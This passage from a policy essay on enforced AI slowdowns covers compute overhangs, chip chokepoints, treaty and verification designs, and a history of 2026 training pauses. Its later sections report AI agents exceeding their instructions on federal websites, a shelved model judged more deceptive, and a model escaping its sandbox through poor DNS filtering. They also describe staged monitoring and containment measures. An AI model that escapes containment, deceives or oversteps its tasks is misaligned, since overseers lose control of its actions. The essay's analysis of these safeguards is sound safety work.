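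A developer that paused alone for longer than these lags could lose its lead, though the lags do not show exactly when. Companies often have unreleased models that are better than their public ones, which makes the true lead longer. Followers might also slow down as they approached a leader that had stopped, because they would have fewer new methods and answers to copy. Even during a pause, developers could not recall the weights of open models that people had already downloaded.

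### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is the unused computing power or know-how that a pause leaves behind, and its size depends on what the pause still allows. Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for two years, while chipmakers keep selling chips and companies use them to run existing models. If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large when the ban ends. A developer that has kept its share of the world's chips could immediately start a run about six times as large as any before the ban. The jump would be bigger if the developer devoted a larger share of its chips to that run.

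Limiting chip production would shrink the jump. If capacity has just grown 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of all chips are less than a year old. If factories then held production at that year's level, two years of output would add 120% to the existing stock, and the next run could be 2.2 times as large. If they made no chips, there would be no jump from added hardware.

Know-how also accumulates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of better algorithms have the same effect as eight times the computing power. The increase in effective compute is the gain from chips multiplied by the gain from algorithms.

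The table applies this to a two-year pause. The last column shows how long the pause would delay AI from reaching a given level if developers used the whole overhang at once and growth then returned to its old rate.

| What happens during the pause | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Jump in effective compute | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only large runs stop | 6.25× | 8× | 50× | None |
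| Large runs stop, and algorithms improve half as fast | 6.25× | 2.8× | 18× | 6 months |
| The same, with chip production held at last year's volume | 2.2× | 2.8× | 6× | 13 months |
| The same, with no chip production | 1× | 2.8× | 2.8× | 18 months |

In the first row, the pause gains no time before more dangerous systems arrive. People get two more years with today's models but two fewer with the models that would have come next. This is a loss if safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones. In the last row, the pause still gains most of the two years, but it requires chip factories to stop production.

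A fiftyfold jump would be large but not unprecedented. OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, not counting better algorithms. Those models came out almost three years apart, whereas after a pause a similar step could take only as long as one training run.

### Whether the jump would happen

The worst case assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate when they cannot train larger models. They would have customers for the computing power, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson 2026) looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was also unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of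 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

However, companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to bring in more money, and a training ban would undermine that expectation. They would also need fewer chips for research. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research and development, according to a 2025 Epoch AI estimate. The boom also depends on outside investors. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of the biggest technology companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses earned in cash. Investors who saw no new models coming might stop lending.

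The length of the pause probably determines which of these effects is larger. Epoch AI finds that developers need between 1 and 3.6 years to build a site that draws a gigawatt, so work on projects that companies had already paid for would continue throughout a six-month pause. But six months of growth at 2.5-fold a year would allow a training run only about 1.6 times as large. A five-year pause could in theory allow a run almost 100 times as large, but it would also give investors plenty of time to lose interest.

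Even after installing the chips, a developer might not use them well at first. Training on many more chips than before causes new kinds of hardware failures and software bugs, which engineers usually learn to handle by increasing the size of their training runs in steps.

An overhang can also build up without a larger training run. If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, companies could run about 21 times as many copies of an equally demanding model after two years. A model that was manageable in 2026 because few copies could run at once might be much harder to manage in 2028. Limiting chip production would prevent this, but limiting training would not.

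### How much research needs large experiments

The table's first two rows differ only in how fast algorithms improve while large runs are banned. Epoch AI considers computing power essential both for large-scale training and for the experiments that lead to further progress. A ban on large runs would slow algorithmic progress if researchers can discover better methods only by testing them at the frontier, but would barely affect it if small experiments are enough.

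The best evidence that scale matters comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gains of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together with other improvements from the literature, these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute.

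Researchers may be able to find an improvement using small models even when it helps large models most. The scientists who introduced the transformer in 2017 used very little compute by today's standards, and the safety methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found on small models also helped larger ones. The growing use of AI agents should make small experiments cheaper and more numerous. A ban on large runs would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, but nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be.

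### Why a fixed cap wears away

Better algorithms also weaken any permanent limit on training compute. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10^26 operations, which about 14,600 H100 chips could perform in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 181 in five years. A developer could then train an equally capable model in the same time with about 80 chips, few enough to fit in a small room. A developer that used the full legal limit could train a model that would have required 181 times the limit when the law passed.

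This estimate is very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. After five years, the number of chips needed would fall from 14,600 to about 4 with a 5-month halving time, and to about 750 with a 14-month one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small models, the methods for training those models have improved at most a hundredfold in eleven years, which implies a halving time of at least 20 months. At 20 months, a developer would still need about 1,800 chips after five years. The cap would then last much longer against someone with a few servers than against a large company.

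The cost of running models is also hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead finds that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens per task. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend shifted by about two-thirds of its original size. Estimates of training efficiency also depend on which tests researchers use, so a government that based a cap on a single estimate could set it far too high or too low.

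Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, so any treaty with a compute threshold would need a way to lower it. Each reduction would bring more developers under the law. A cap therefore works best as a way to gain several years while there are still few developers to monitor.

### Chokepoints in the chip supply

Governments could limit the supply of AI chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. Its most advanced production lines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

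The writer Gwern Branwen proposed using this concentration in his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, named for the decades-long trend for chips to hold ever more transistors. He asked how to delay brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, which would need far more computing power than existed at the time. Each new generation of chip factory costs more than the last, so fewer companies can afford one. The factories are also hard to hide, and governments could regulate or even destroy them. He concluded that regulating chip factories worldwide could delay brain emulation.

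American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China, have since tested part of this idea on one country. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. They estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia overall. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, and doubt that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

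Memory is a second bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but that Chinese production should narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling does happen on a large scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

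The controls support Branwen's claim that governments can hold back chipmaking for years. They are weaker evidence that governments can hold back AI, because Chinese models are close to the frontier. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which a worldwide limit might not do. Once China has one, other governments will find it harder to enforce a worldwide limit without China's consent.

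### What the figures say about feasibility and risk

The figures are most useful for judging whether a restriction could work. Epoch AI's map of AI data centres covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Its researchers had no right to enter the sites and relied mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Inspectors with legal powers could presumably find much more, but satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing.

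The same figures are of little use for estimating existential risk, because nobody knows how much danger a given amount of computing power creates. A training run six times as large might produce a slightly better assistant or the first model that could escape human control, and the same chips could train a well-aligned model or a misaligned one. No model has yet been able to escape control, so past growth in chip sales cannot be used to estimate how much computing power that would take. Sales growth also does not measure how quickly alignment research reduces the danger.

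## Designs for an enforced slowdown and how it could be checked

Three detailed designs show what an agreement to hold AI back would involve. All start with chips, which are scarcer and easier to find than algorithms. They differ in how much AI development they would stop and for how long.

### A treaty that halts large training runs

The strictest design comes from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It sets these limits on training compute:

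- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Models that already exist may keep running, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

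The top limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A technical body could exempt safety tests, medical software, self-driving cars and other narrow uses.

The treaty would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered and monitored building. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build dangerous models with ever fewer chips.

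Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member could use "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

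The halt has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, expert agreement on methods for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models seemed unable to help much in creating superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate AI research, governments would need more invasive controls on how people use them. AI agents now do a growing share of that research, so a treaty signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

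### Caps on size and speed

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes capping both the compute used to train any one neural network and the speed at which the network runs. Aguirre is a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute. His example caps are 10^26 operations for training and 10^16 operations per second for running, about the peak speed of ten H100s. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to handle text as fast as a person does. The speed cap would therefore rule out anything like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers.

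The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the cap. Within about a year, chips in powerful clusters would need regular permission from a "custodian", possibly the chip's manufacturer, to keep computing. The custodian would see how much computing the chips did, but not the data or the models. An international agreement would then give a new UN agency the same power to refuse permission. Several custodians could also share control. For example, if four out of five had to approve, any two could shut a system down by refusing.

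Research and smaller models could continue. Aguirre thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI by combining capped general models with very capable narrow ones. The agency could raise the cap if developers could guarantee safety, preferably with mathematical proof, and lower it as algorithms improved.

His training cap is 100 times higher than MIRI's, but the largest models already exceed it. Because he would not restrict research, the agency would probably have to keep lowering the cap. He also acknowledges that enough capped networks, connected in the right way, might form a superhuman system.

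### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find almost all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training and selling models there, up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

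In the mid-2030s, both countries pause once their models match the most capable humans. They keep these models in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Other AIs watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. The models then do alignment research. Once people are very sure that the resulting AIs are aligned, they give those AIs final control over nuclear weapons and similar powers, and superintelligence follows.

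Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Agreements fall apart, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did when it expired in 2026. More time would also help secret projects, make dangerous AI cheaper to train and prolong the world's exposure to other risks.

| | MIRI's treaty | Aguirre's caps | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of measure | Halt | Indefinite cap | Slowdown, then a pause |
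| Main limit | 10^24 operations per training run | 10^26 operations for training, 10^16 per second for running | A capability ceiling that rises by agreement |
| What continues | Existing models, narrow AI and small training runs | Research and all smaller models | Commercial AI below the ceiling |
| Main enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Chips that stop without permission | Mutual audits and control of the chip supply |
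| What ends it | A long record of success in alignment | Strong safety guarantees | Confidence that AI is aligned, around 2040 |

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about using AI to solve alignment. Plan A needs models clever enough to do the research but not to escape. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on having such models, because early ones may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. If they are right, Plan A's pause could end with alignment still unsolved. Otherwise, their treaty would delay both the solution and the benefits of AI by many years.

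### Finding the chips

Governments would start by counting chips. Sales records from Nvidia and its few competitors show who bought existing chips, and inspectors at factories could log new ones. These records reveal large purchases but can miss resales and smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. An international register of chips is still only a proposal.

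Next, owners would register their data centres, and officials would compare the registrations with the sales records. Large sites could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into shared buildings and use them remotely. Small clusters are the hardest to find, but they also take the longest to train a forbidden model, as these figures from the draft treaty show.

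| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities should have found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty's main text is stricter than this timetable. It gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, although according to its appendix, the smallest ones may take up to two years.

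Satellites and electricity records can reveal undeclared sites. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s need 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and their cooling equipment is visible from above. Sixteen H100s need about as much power as six electric heaters and could be in any office.

Researchers already use satellite images this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found them useful as an independent check on what companies disclose. But the images give only rough chip counts, so an owner could leave some chips out of a declaration without contradicting them. A government could also hide a data centre inside another facility that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all such facilities.

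According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. That might not be enough for MIRI's treaty. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 150,000 H100s, which could exceed the treaty's training limit in under two hours.

Plan A can tolerate more cheating because it only has to keep legal projects well ahead of secret ones. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. But the plan's team had different intuitions about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes the uncertainty as substantial. Kokotajlo also wants legal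 projects to be open, so a secret project could learn from them.

### Checking what the chips compute

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they also need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Built-in security features could confirm a chip's location and the type of work it was doing, or stop it from running without a licence. But the owner has physical control of the chip and might tamper with it.

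Aguirre points out that other products already have similar features, such as Apple's remote lock for stolen devices, and he thinks AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips could withstand tampering by a government, and they expect better protection to take two to five years to develop. Even if factories could then add it to existing chips, a treaty signed now would have to begin without it.

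A simpler method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training currently requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. This would fail if developers learned to train large models with little communication. They are still far from that. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Alexander's blog, puts the largest successful decentralized training run at only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

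Inspectors could also install network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *Research Note*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between the chips would be harder and would have to begin gradually. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for countries that do not trust each other to use such taps:

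1. A tap records the traffic, and a simple device computes a digital fingerprint of each record. If anyone later alters the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.
2. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
3. A computer with no outside connection repeats the work in those records and compares the results.
4. The inspectors learn whether the results match, but not the secrets in the data.

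Random checks work well against large violations. If inspectors repeat 1% of the work and an illegal training run fills 300 records, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If it fills only ten, the chance is about 10%. The method also fails if the operator sends data around the taps.

Network taps are ordinary equipment, but using them to enforce an AI treaty is still a proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential checks could help prevent an AI arms race. It may not be possible to check some uses of AI, though. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

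### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can find undeclared chips, broken seals and disconnected cameras, but they can fail if a government delays them or keeps them away from the right building. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Its work shows that continuous monitoring is practical, but camera footage cannot reveal what a chip is computing.

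MIRI's draft would also allow surprise inspections of suspicious sites. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other could still use its spies and, with credible evidence, take Protective Actions. A blocked inspection could therefore lead to sabotage or a military strike that the inspection might have made unnecessary.

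Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites and sensors miss, such as secret research or plans to break the agreement. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until senior scientists defected. MIRI's draft would let people report anonymously, cancel confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. Whistleblowing could fail if a project employed only a few loyal people or if a government threatened relatives who stayed behind. The European Union already protects people who report violations of its AI law, but the international asylum scheme is only a proposal.

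Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if they disappear into secret projects. A new approach to AI that needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described something closer to an artificial Slow Zone than any of these designs. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he imagined an AI somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, and also work to end disease and scarcity.

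Goertzel wanted the Nanny to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing things most people would oppose. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Like the physics of Vinge's Slow Zone, a successful Nanny would restrain everyone at once without relying on governments to keep their promises. But people would have to build it, and they could make mistakes. Building an AI that could control the world and still follow its instructions for two centuries would require much of the alignment knowledge that the delay is supposed to provide.

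One reply is that the Nanny would be easier to align than a superintelligence because it would not keep redesigning itself. That might make its goals more stable, but they would also have to be correct. If its builders misdescribed what people would oppose, they might be unable to fix the mistake, because the Nanny would control the robots and resist changes to its goals.

Plan A also gives AI power over governments, but only after years of alignment work, whereas the Nanny would take control first to gain time for research. Waiting partly avoids the objection to Goertzel's idea, but people would still have to control the earlier AIs that do the alignment research before anyone knows whether to trust them.

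### Surveillance and concentrated power

Many people fear that any serious attempt to stop a technology worldwide would need a police state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his extreme example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, a government would have to stop every one of them in advance.

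Bostrom considered, as one response, a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officials to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building it, and he warned that creating the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Bostrom's work, sees the proposal as an example of how fear of extinction can be used to justify extreme measures. The economist Bryan Caplan raised a related worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that free countries help undermine totalitarian ones by showing people a better way to live, so a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past tyrannies. If it lasted forever, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

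The designers of AI slowdowns reply that they want to monitor chips, not people's private lives. Aguirre's rules would apply mainly to a few large companies, and Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that many. The essay on Alexander's blog cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could organize that in secret, so governments would not need to search people's homes.

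This is a good reply for now, but it depends on training continuing to need a lot of compute. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed about threefold a year, training a model as capable as today's would take less than 0.4% of the world's devices after three years and about one in a million after ten, so monitoring only data centres would no longer be enough.

MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by banning the research that makes training cheaper. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and punishing those who broke the rules. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, but acknowledge that its constitutionality remains unresolved. Their proposal would intrude on far fewer people than Bostrom's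 freedom tags, but it would still severely restrict AI researchers' freedom.

The designs would also concentrate power in a few governments. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto changes to the rules, and in Alexander's account of Plan A other countries are "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty. They argue that racing is worse because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, the treaty would give governments new powers when there was no imminent threat to prevent.

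Even with perfect monitoring, governments would still have to decide how to use those powers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see what everyone is computing but lacks procedures for deciding what to allow. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to hold it back.

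Alexander thinks China would accept an enforced tie because it is currently losing the race. That explains China's agreement better than America's. In the story, the United States agrees because the authors assume it makes only good choices. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending "what would actually be good", even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

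## Slowdowns that companies and governments have tried

People have been trying to slow frontier AI since 2023. Most attempts were requests that nobody had to follow, but in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training and the US government briefly took two models off the market.

| Date | Attempt | Kind of measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter to all AI laboratories | Six-month pause | No laboratory agreed to it |
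| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Halt | No government has imposed one |
| June 2026 | US order to Anthropic | Withdrawal of two finished models | Anthropic complied for 19 days |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter to the US government | Request for tools to slow down later | Two companies endorsed it |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's first pause | Partial pause in training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
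| September 2026 | OpenAI's second pause | Pause in training and testing the newest models | 11 days |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Safety controls with no speed limit | Six companies signed |

### Three open letters

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments step in if the laboratories did not act quickly.

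No laboratory agreed to the pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may, for its own reasons, have done roughly what the signatories wanted. Google was already training Gemini, which it released in December and presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

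Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants a slowdown but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what developers would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose made a similar objection at the time. The objection is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for rules and outside audits, which take years to set up however capable the models are. If governments had started building verification systems in 2023, they might have had some ready by 2026.

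The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as public figures from opposing political camps. But the statement set no test for when a model was getting too close to superintelligence, so a developer could have agreed with it and continued training.

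The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 had much more direct influence over the work. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. These people could have slowed their own companies, but they asked the government to help develop ways to slow everyone. That is how developers would behave in a stag hunt, where each is willing to hold back only if the others do. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so it does not show what the signatories would do if their rivals slowed down.

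### The government withdraws two models

The US government had already shown in June that it could make a developer stop selling a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

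An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the government now has a licensing system in practice.

The case shows that officials can get a leading American company to comply quickly without a new law. It provides much less evidence about slowing AI, because withdrawing a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one. A long sales ban would eventually reduce the money available for training, but 19 days is too short for that. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the models were safer when they returned. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses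 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### OpenAI's first pause

After the July escape, OpenAI paused only some work on its frontier models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped these models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

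On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other training and work on products for customers continued.

Besides the escape, OpenAI's reasons included early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a danger level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources towards safety.

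OpenAI spent much of the time on containment. It isolated risky jobs from one another and from the internet, removed shared software that an agent might exploit, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. The monitoring works in stages:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine what the model has done.
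3. The system aims to alert people within 30 minutes of flagging the activity.
4. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also reports "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Because monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, it could slow development slightly even after a pause ends.

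Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join it in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

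### The second pause

On September 20, a model that OpenAI was training to search for information found a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran. 北京商报 reports that the model first tried to open a search engine and failed, then exploited poor filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a public chatbot outside.

On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional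 safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, but not ChatGPT or the service it sells to software developers. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspirational standard for this documentation is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

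OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The public did not hear about the restart until late October, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company had resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

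According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

The September escape was an accidental test of how OpenAI had used its first pause. Monitoring worked well, raising an alarm within 15 minutes and reaching human reviewers three minutes later, but containment failed because the sandbox still had a hole in it. The model also attempted the escape even though its training had already penalized this kind of behaviour. OpenAI therefore seems to have improved faster at catching misaligned behaviour than at preventing it. Catching it is valuable, but may not be enough with a model that can do serious damage in 15 minutes or avoid setting off the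 alarm.

Neither pause delayed OpenAI much. Together they lasted about 25 days, much less than the best open-weight model's 93-day lag behind a comparable closed model in December. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after it published its concerns about Astra's hacking ability.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its assigned tasks.

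Giving up a planned release is stronger evidence of concern about existential risk than signing a letter, because it delays revenue. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them or ignores its instructions, so a company with no such concern might have made the same decision. A harder test would be whether the company would hold back a model that customers wanted but safety researchers distrusted.

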